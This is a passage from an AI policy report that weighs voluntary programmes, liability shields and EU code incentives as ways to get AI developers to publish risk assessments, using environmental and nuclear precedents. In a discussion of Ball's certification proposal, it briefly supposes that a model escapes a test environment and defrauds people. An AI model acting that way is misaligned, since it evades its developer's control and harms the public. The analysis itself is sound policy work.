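Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, tried to isolate the programme's effect. Among 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined, they compared the 126 plants that had made their own commitments with the 1,908 that had not. Between 1991 and 1995 the committed plants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 46.3%, and the other plants cut theirs by 42.8%. After allowing for differences such as plant size, inspections and local conditions, the researchers found that commitment had no significant effect. The gap was wider in a sample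 of 8,583 plants (50.9% against 38.6%), but the effect was still not significant.

If a company that joined cleaned up all its plants, a comparison between those plants would miss the benefit. Bi and Khanna (2012; a different Khanna), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found instead that participating plants reduced their releases significantly faster than others. When Vidovic and Khanna applied the method from an earlier version of that paper to their own data, participation appeared to increase releases slightly. Since the results vary with the sample and the method, a government should not count on a programme like this for large reductions.

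Bigger polluters were more likely to join, which fits the condition. The law already required them to report their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so joining revealed little new information and d was small. The EPA had first published the register shortly before the programme began, and Vidovic and Khanna suggest that this publicity may explain some of the reductions. Researchers could evaluate the programme only because reporting to the register was mandatory, and no comparable register covers the harm that AI systems do.

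### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, grew out of a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the worst company's conduct hurt the reputation of all of them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to follow it. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the association also used voluntary improvements to discourage new regulation.

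The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no pollution targets. Members graded their own progress, and no outside check was required. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the time of the first large evaluation, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can penalise one another.

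King and Lenox published that evaluation in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and type. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, and so were dirtier ones. That last pattern is the reverse of the self-selection in the first example, and it is what the condition predicts when membership reveals nothing. Members also improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants, so it is weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm and better evidence that membership did not help.

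The figures might still be unfair to members. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. But a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result for members after trying to correct for the kinds of firm that joined. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

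The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

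A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so managers have more reason to use advice on preventing explosions. If this is right, a voluntary code for AI would do more to prevent problems that hurt the developer, such as outages and stolen model weights, than problems that hurt other people, such as the CV tool's wrongful rejections.

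The association later tightened the programme. From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

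### Official praise and fewer inspections

In 2000 the EPA launched the National Environmental Performance Track, which offered larger rewards. Members received public praise, a low priority for routine inspections, less frequent reporting and faster handling of some permits. In return they had to comply substantially with existing law and make progress towards environmental goals they chose themselves. Stephen Johnson, who headed the agency under President George W. Bush, credited the programme with "delivering impressive environmental results".

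In *Performance Track's Postmortem*, Coglianese and Nash (2014) found no evidence for claims like this. They compared five members with five similar facilities outside the programme and surveyed a much larger number of both. The members performed decently but not demonstrably better than other facilities in their industries. The programme attracted facilities that valued government recognition more than others did and reached out more readily to officials and community groups. The EPA's inspector general had already found in 2007 that only some members had better-than-average environmental records.

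Performance Track also stayed small. It admitted 783 facilities in total and had 547 when the EPA closed it in 2009. Five organisations, including the US Postal Service and Johnson & Johnson, supplied 142 of the remaining facilities. Across the agency's voluntary programmes, larger rewards went with lower participation, a pattern Coglianese and Nash call a participation paradox. A likely reason is that an agency cannot responsibly relax inspections for a company it has not examined. The screening, paperwork and site visits raise c along with R. A certificate needs much less checking, which helps to explain how 33/50 signed up 1,300 companies.

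A government planning to reward AI developers with lighter supervision should expect the same difficulty. It would need staff who can judge a risk assessment before it grants the reward, and the firms most willing to apply may be those with good public affairs departments. The programmes also cost money to run. In 2006 the EPA's managers estimated that all its voluntary programmes together cost about $350 million a year.

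Performance Track was modelled on the Voluntary Protection Programs, which the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has run since the 1980s. Approved workplaces can fly a special flag and appear on the agency's website. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) cites these programmes to support offering AI developers prizes and public rankings for safety. Arbel says that participants have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, and that the programmes work because visible honours change what engineers aim for.

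The figure does not show that the programme reduces injuries, because workplaces need low injury rates to join. If seven workplaces of equal size had 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 injuries a year for every 100 workers, the average would be 4. A programme that admitted only those with 3 or fewer would have members averaging 2, half the industry rate, before it had prevented any injuries. A fair test would follow workplaces before and after they joined and compare them with similar ones that never applied. Employers also keep the injury records, so membership that depends on low injury rates gives them a reason to record fewer injuries.

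The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also raised doubts about the admissions process. It reported in 2009 that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified workplaces took part, and that the agency had no adequate measures of whether the programmes worked. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that the evidence on OSHA's programmes reinforced their findings on Performance Track.

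Recognition may still be useful. Arbel also cites the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, an American prize for well-run organisations that carries no money. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which manages the award, estimated benefits of roughly 820 times the cost, mostly from improvements that firms made while pursuing it. The estimate deserves some scepticism because the agency commissioned it for its own programme. The award also encourages firms to run themselves better, which they profit from anyway. Publishing a tool's age bias is harder to encourage with a prize, because the vendor loses by it.

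### The nuclear industry's institute

The most encouraging precedent is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise their own standards. Its teams inspect members' plants and report the results to the companies' chief executives. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

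The institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had few members, so each one's conduct mattered and free-riders were easy to spot. Regulation limited economic competition between them, so a company lost little by sharing what it had learned from a mistake. Most importantly, the institute was backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

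In the condition, q and M were both large because a second serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country, and a forced shutdown costs its owner a great deal. The value of d was modest because peers could learn of a fault without competitors using it to win customers.

Arbel uses the institute as an example of safety culture arriving before regulation. Regulators did later adopt some of its standards, but the commission was already supervising nuclear plants when the accident happened. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the industry created the institute after direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island, and that the commission still monitors plants closely. The case therefore supports adding self-policing to strong regulation, but provides little support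 for replacing regulation with it.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some respects. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a catastrophe at one would damage the others. But AI developers compete fiercely, and those in America have no federal regulator that can shut down a dangerous model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. Thomas argues that a voluntary body cannot stop developers from cutting corners to keep up with one another. He wants Congress to make membership compulsory for frontier developers, as it is for American stockbrokers in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which has more than 3,000 member firms. The developers would help write the rules, and a federal agency could overrule them.

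Makers of hiring software have even less in common with nuclear operators. If one vendor's tool unfairly rejects older applicants, other vendors have little reason to fear that the government will shut them down.

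## Can protection from lawsuits buy better risk assessments?

American lawmakers have proposed a much larger reward for AI developers than a certificate or a flag. A developer that published certain documents about its product would become immune from some lawsuits over harm the product caused. This would cost the government almost nothing and address the fear of lawsuits that keeps companies quiet. The burden would fall on people injured by the product, who would lose a claim for compensation.

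A legislature can protect a published risk assessment, for example by barring injured people from using it as evidence. That reduces L, the developer's expected loss from lawsuits and damage to its reputation as a result of publishing. The legislature can instead protect the developer from claims over the harm itself, whatever the evidence. This also covers claims the developer would have faced if it had published nothing, so the reward, R, can be far larger than the loss from being open. Most of the American bills take the second approach.

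### The RISE Act

In June 2025 U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill would protect developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement.

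Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to summarise a patient's records. The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient could still sue the doctor, but a developer that had met the bill's conditions would be immune. The immunity covers "errors", which include failures at tasks the product is openly or implicitly advertised as doing, and false, misleading or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. As worded, the immunity would also block claims by people who never hired the professional, such as a driver hurt when a bridge collapses because a licensed engineer relied on an AI tool's faulty calculation.

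To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. One is a model card with the usual contents, which the developer must write "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", so a card with little detail would qualify if other developers' cards had equally little. The other is a model specification containing the instructions that shape the system's behaviour. These include the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before a user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the tool's known limits and failures.

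The bill lets developers redact only the specification, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety. They must justify each redaction in writing. A developer loses its immunity if it was reckless or committed wilful misconduct, and the immunity does not cover fraud claims.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. If it learns on 1 March that the tool drops allergies from records longer than 20 pages, it has until 31 March to warn doctors. If the fault injures a patient on 20 March, the developer is still immune unless it was reckless. If the developer misses the deadline and the missing warning leads to an injury on 10 April, the patient can sue. If an unrelated error causes that injury, the late update doesn't remove the developer's immunity. The 30 days start when the developer discovers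 the fault, which gives it a reason not to look very hard for faults in a product it has already sold.

The bill's findings state that professionals know too little about many AI systems to judge when to use them. Unlike most of the buyers described earlier, a doctor who will have to pay for a tool's mistakes has good reason to read its model card. But the bill shifts the cost of errors from the developer, who can make them rarer, to the doctor, who can only catch them. Developers would still face some pressure to reduce errors if doctors, hospitals and their insurers paid more for accurate tools.

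None of this would help the CV vendor. Recruiters generally don't need a licence, and the applicants they reject are not their clients.

### The Illinois bill

In 2026, Illinois considered a bill to shield AI developers from liability for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about through either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

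Under these thresholds, victims' families could sue a developer for negligence if its model helped a terrorist make a nerve agent that killed 99 people and injured nobody else. Oddly, the developer could be immune if the attack killed 100.

The developer had to publish a safety protocol, which is roughly what other laws call a safety framework, and follow it before release. It also had to publish a transparency report when it released the model. It lost the shield if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that wanted the shield as cheaply as possible might have written this:

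| Subject | A minimal protocol |
|---|---|
| Tests | We ask the model 50 questions about weapons and cyberattacks. |
| Danger thresholds and possible responses | If it answers more than 40 correctly, we may consider further safeguards. |
| Safeguards and how well they work | We train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and staff check a sample of its refusals. |
| Outside assessors | We do not use any. |
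| Security of the model weights | Only authorised staff have access. Further details redacted. |
| Monitoring after release | We read complaints and respond as appropriate. |
| When a model needs further assessment | Our head of research decides. |

The transparency report could be shorter still. It had to name the model, summarise the test results and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found. "Model X answered 31 of 50 questions correctly, which is below our threshold, so we took no further steps" would arguably have been enough. The developer had to say "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so "we do not use any" was a valid answer. It could also make "appropriate" redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information without having to explain them, which the RISE Act would require.

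A developer that did this little would have run some legal risk, because the bill's protection excluded recklessness and a jury might decide that releasing a powerful model after 50 questions was reckless. That exclusion was the only real check on quality, since the bill made no official responsible for reading the documents. On a plain reading, the developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so it could have stopped monitoring the next day and kept its protection from lawsuits. It could also have skipped both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

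Developers that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose models, or by reaching an agreement with a federal agency. The agency would get access to the developer's models for testing and could publish information about its evaluations of released models. This was the most useful part of the bill, since officials would have learned things the developer had not chosen to tell them. But a developer could choose an easier route instead. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If courts had decided that California's law on safety frameworks qualified, Illinois would have granted immunity in return for documents that large developers had to publish anyway.

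OpenAI backed the bill that spring. Its spokesperson argued that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an overstatement, because developers would still have been liable for smaller disasters and for recklessness. But the law professors Munis interviewed were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies that do highly dangerous things are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

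In mid-May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill for other reasons, including consistency with emerging national standards, and had been "silent" on liability. Her account is hard to reconcile with Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which reported that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026).

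OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a stricter Illinois bill that requires outside audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it that summer (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). This is only one case, and public anger over the shield may have influenced OpenAI. Still, it suggests that a legislature can get more from the largest developers than SB 3444 called for, without offering immunity in return.

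### Defences for following a standard

Texas offers a much smaller reward. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans certain harmful uses of AI and provides defences to companies accused of breaking the law. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, through feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It also does so if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also describes the defence as a reward for self-discovery, while Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes it more broadly, as an affirmative defence for companies that comply with a recognised framework.

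This encourages companies to look for faults, which the RISE Act's 30-day rule does not. But the clause does not require a company to publish the faults it finds, or even to fix them. The protection is also worth little, because the law poses little threat. Only the state can enforce it, so injured people cannot sue under it. A company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can go to court, and the penalty for a violation it cannot correct is at most $200,000. The law bans only intentional discrimination, and unequal results are not enough to prove intent. If the CV tool rejected older applicants by accident, the vendor would not need the Texas defence.

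Colorado tried a stronger version. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Companies using these systems also had to assess their impact and run a risk-management programme that met NIST's framework or a similar standard. Developers and users who followed a recognised framework could cite that as a defence in a case brought by the attorney general. The threat of such a case would have given a CV vendor a reason to follow one.

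Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the defences. The law firm considers the loss of the defences less significant than it looks, because the new duties are clearer and companies have less need of a defence. Once the act no longer required companies to take reasonable care, proof that they had done so was of little use. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, objected that the state had removed important safety and testing requirements.

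Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont ask for more information than the Texas law does. Fryc explains that they would protect developers from product-liability suits if they tested and audited their systems according to industry best practice and sent a data sheet to the state attorney general. The sheet would cover:

- the system's intended uses
- the data used to train it, including its sources and volume
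- the foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them
- the results of red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find faults, and the steps taken in response.

These bills come closer to producing a real risk assessment. A developer would have to report actual results, and an attorney general who later investigated an accident could compare them with what happened. Sending the sheet to an official also keeps it from competitors, which removes most of K, the advantage they gain from reading it. But customers could not read it either, and an attorney general's office may not have anyone who can tell a good red-teaming exercise from a poor one. "Industry best practice" has the same weakness as the RISE Act's comparison with peers, since the industry largely sets the standard for itself.

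### What immunity does to care

The main objection to these shields is that they remove a reason for developers to be careful in exchange for a document. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the key advantage of liability is that it directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, which is that a developer can profit from a model while other people bear much of the risk. Making the developer pay for the damage gives it a reason to treat other people's losses as its own.

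Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. A safeguard that costs $600,000 a year would halve the chance and prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. If the developer left out the safeguard and the disaster happened, a court would probably find the developer negligent and make it pay for the damage. So the developer would rather spend $600,000 a year on the safeguard than face an expected bill of $2 million a year.

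Now suppose that publishing a $100,000 report makes the developer immune from lawsuits. If it publishes the report and drops the safeguard, it saves $500,000 a year, while expected harm to the public rises by $1 million. The report might even accurately state that the safeguard is missing. A better report would cost more and provide the same immunity, so the developer has no reason to write one.

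The reward is also largest for the developers that most need to spend on safety. If a more dangerous model needed $1.2 million of safeguards, the same report would save its developer $1.1 million. In the voluntary programmes described earlier, risky firms tended to stay out when joining would reveal their faults. Immunity would bring them in, because they would gain the most from it and could publish their faults with less fear of being sued. A regulator would then get reports from the firms it most wants to hear from, but those firms would also benefit the most at the public's expense.

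Protection from lawsuits does less damage if it excludes recklessness. A developer that knew a safeguard would halve the risk and left it out anyway might well be reckless, and so lose the protection. But the protection would still cover ordinary carelessness, such as failing to think of a test or to pass on a warning, and these are the failures that a good risk assessment should prevent.

Weil would move the law in the opposite direction. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The developer in the example would then buy the safeguard and also pay for any disaster that happened despite it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) also told California's advisers that without liability, insurance would probably not make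 developers bear the costs of their products, since a company needs little insurance against claims that nobody can bring.

However, lawsuits put much less pressure on some developers than the example assumes. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a start-up worth $50 million faced the same risk of disaster, its expected loss would be only $50,000 a year, so it would not spend $600,000 on the safeguard even without a shield. A shield does less harm when a developer has little to fear from lawsuits, but it is also a weak reward.

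### The replies

Defenders of liability shields can reply that fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from writing down what they know. The safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues proposed would also ease that fear, but within a regulatory regime where officials could demand more information.

The fear is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Fryc points out that most American courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards, even when no law requires them. A well-documented assessment can therefore help a developer show that it took reasonable care. But companies that followed standards have still had to pay punitive damages, for instance when they knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it. Developers are in the most legal danger when they know about a risk and do nothing. A developer that publishes an assessment and acts on it may find that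 L is small.

If L is the problem, a legislature could protect the assessment and leave the developer liable for the harm. In the example, courts could not use the report against the developer, but victims could still sue if they could prove carelessness with other evidence. The developer would keep buying the safeguard. Victims would lose useful evidence, but this drawback is far smaller than that of immunity.

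In return for immunity, legislatures could also require developers to run specified tests, justify their redactions, continue monitoring after release, or have an outsider check the results. Each condition would make it harder to pass off the low-effort report in the table as a real one, but would also make joining more burdensome. In the EPA's voluntary programmes, larger rewards went with more screening and fewer participants, and a liability shield with demanding conditions would probably also attract fewer developers.

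Lawmakers could instead offer a weaker protection, such as a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Victims could still win, so developers would still have a reason to be careful. However, people who sue for negligence already normally have to prove carelessness. Unless the law also requires stronger proof than usual, the presumption may change little, and developers may do little to earn it.

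### Letting private bodies certify developers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed that the reward should depend on what a developer does as well as what it publishes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) described a scheme in which a government commission would license several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards. Developers could choose a body and ask it for certification, and it would audit them once a year.

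A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The protection would not cover the developer's own use of its models, so if a model escaped from a test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the developer.

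Ball bases his case for this on the faults of lawsuits. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts establish few facts and set few precedents. Juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of the money reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to target the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer) that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus carelessly, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm.

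He also compares AI with electricity and telephone networks. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. General-purpose AI has so many possible uses that a developer could foresee almost any crime in some form. The usual test of foreseeable harm therefore gives developers little guidance. The comparison is weaker for dangerous abilities that a developer can test for and restrict. A phone company would have to listen to everyone's calls to stop one caller from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to explain it.

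An essay in The Dispatch identified a tension in this kind of private governance. Developers will join only if lawsuits are a serious threat, so a government that fixed the faults of liability law would weaken its own scheme. The same tension affects every shield in this section. The public loses a lot by granting immunity if lawsuits make developers much more careful, but if they don't, immunity may not be worth much to developers. Ball's argument avoids this problem if lawsuits are costly but unpredictable, because developers would then do a lot to avoid them while the public would lose little useful deterrence. He points to the 1980s, when uncertainty over liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to get insurance. However, he offers no measurements of how lawsuits affect AI developers, and few such cases have reached a verdict.

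The private bodies could also become too friendly with the companies they certify, since developers would prefer a lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the body's licence, which would strip the protection from every developer it had certified. If one developer caused a disaster under a lax certifier, the others it had certified would lose their protection too. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation, but it would also make the penalty hard to use. If one body had certified most of the frontier developers, the commission would have to expose them all to lawsuits at once, and it might overlook the failure instead.

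Ball also suggests a version that protects developers only when the damage is below a limit, such as $500 million. Above that, they would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. This is almost the reverse of the Illinois bill, which gave immunity only for the largest disasters. Ball's version makes more sense, because a regulator can learn from smaller, more frequent harms whether certification is working, while developers keep their full incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

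Ball's connections matter when weighing his argument. He wrote the proposal as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that backed a similar bill in California, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. The reward was hard to get through California's legislature. An early version of the bill, SB 813, whose drafts CalMatters compiles (2026), gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over injury and property damage. In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, was still reworking the legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The official summary of the law California enacted in September 2026 mentions no such presumption. The law requires a state agency to begin selecting and regulating independent verification organisations by January 2028.

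Connecticut went further in 2026 by letting companies that use AI apply to its consumer protection department for a safe harbour. An approved company is presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy laws, and gets at least 10 days to fix a violation before the state acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). From July 2027 the department will also approve up to five outside organisations to check AI models against safety standards. The law firm Freshfields believes this is the first state programme of its kind, and notes that the results can be used as evidence in only some private lawsuits. Nobody yet knows whether companies will join or whether those that do will become safer.

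In autumn 2026, senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal penalties for the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If they succeed, developers will value protection from lawsuits more, and a government could demand much more in return than a high-level summary.

The CV vendor would need a different kind of legal protection, because rejected applicants usually sue under discrimination law, which Ball's safe harbour does not cover. Ball writes that a legislature wanting to include algorithmic bias would have to add protection from civil rights claims. Applicants could then still sue the employer, but they would seldom know that the tool had treated them unfairly. They would depend on the vendor's report to find out, and a vendor that had already secured immunity with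 a vague report would have no legal reason to tell them.

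## Can lighter supervision and smaller fines persuade developers to publish?

A regulator that can already inspect and fine companies can reward them without taking away anyone's right to sue. It can ask cooperative developers fewer questions, give them a simpler way to prove compliance and reduce any fine. The European Union does this through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Several American proposals instead use regulatory sandboxes, in which a company gets temporary relief from certain rules and reports on what happens.

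### The duties beneath the EU code

The code is based on the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it signs the code. Each company must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

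The Act adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

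The Act requires a risk assessment from the largest developers but does not require them to publish it. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish only a summary of their training data.

### What signers agree to do

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's short clauses on systemic risk into detailed steps. A developer that signs writes a safety framework with measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level reached so far. Before release, it must identify the risks, test for them, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

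The signer then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. This improves on the minimal protocol that the Illinois bill would have accepted, because seeing the questions and answers lets officials judge whether the questions were any good, which they can't do from a score such as 31 out of 50.

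Signers must keep monitoring their models after release, and can choose methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and logging that protects privacy. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Signers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, so outsiders can publish faults that the developer would have kept quiet.

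Signers have two days to file a first report if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The public sees much less than the regulator. Signers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial details. Under the code, developers mainly give information to a regulator that must keep it confidential. This keeps the details from rivals, as the data sheets for state attorneys general would, and probably makes developers franker. But customers and researchers have to rely on whatever the developer thinks it necessary to summarise.

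### What signing earns

The European Commission's guidelines describe three benefits of signing the code. Signers can show compliance by following it, and officials will concentrate on checking that they do. The second benefit is "increased trust". The third is that when the Commission sets a fine, it may count in signers' favour the commitments they have carried out.

A company that doesn't sign the code must explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. Officials give up unusually little by rewarding signers with fewer questions, and the reward is hard to abuse, as long as signers have already answered the questions that are dropped.

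Even with these benefits, a developer that signs the code and follows every step could in principle still receive a fine, because signing does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. Only compliance with the EU's formal technical standards will do that, and the code is a temporary substitute until those standards are ready.

The discount on fines is worth little unless fines are likely. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Suppose it expects a fine for a breach to be €100 million, and that signing would cut this by a fifth. If the chance of a fine is 2% a year, the discount is worth €400,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of that size, compared with €4 million if the chance is 20%.

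### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is now slightly shorter:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
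| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |

Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It seems to have found risk assessment for officials easier to accept than the code's terms on documentation and training data.

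The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so the long list of signatories makes the code's reach look greater than it is. A small developer without such a model can sign the whole code and never have to write a model report.

### Is the code voluntary?

Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to assess its most capable models, just as OpenAI does. A developer can choose how to prove that it has done so.

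In the American programmes described earlier, a company that stayed out avoided the cost of the work, c, and most of the cost of disclosure, d. A developer that rejects the EU code must still comply with the Act, so it saves only the difference between the cost of the code and the cost of its own method. Suppose the code would cost it €6 million, while its own method would cost €5 million plus another €2 million for answering extra questions. It would sign to save €1 million. Without the Act, it could do nothing and save the whole €6 million, and "increased trust" would hardly persuade it to sign.

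The list of signers is therefore good evidence that developers like having a clear way to meet their legal obligations. It provides almost no evidence that the same small rewards would work where they have no such obligations.

The year before enforcement began also shows that a duty achieves little without a credible penalty. From August 2025, the law required developers to publish summaries of their training data. A year later, many had supplied only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

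### What the Commission has done with its powers

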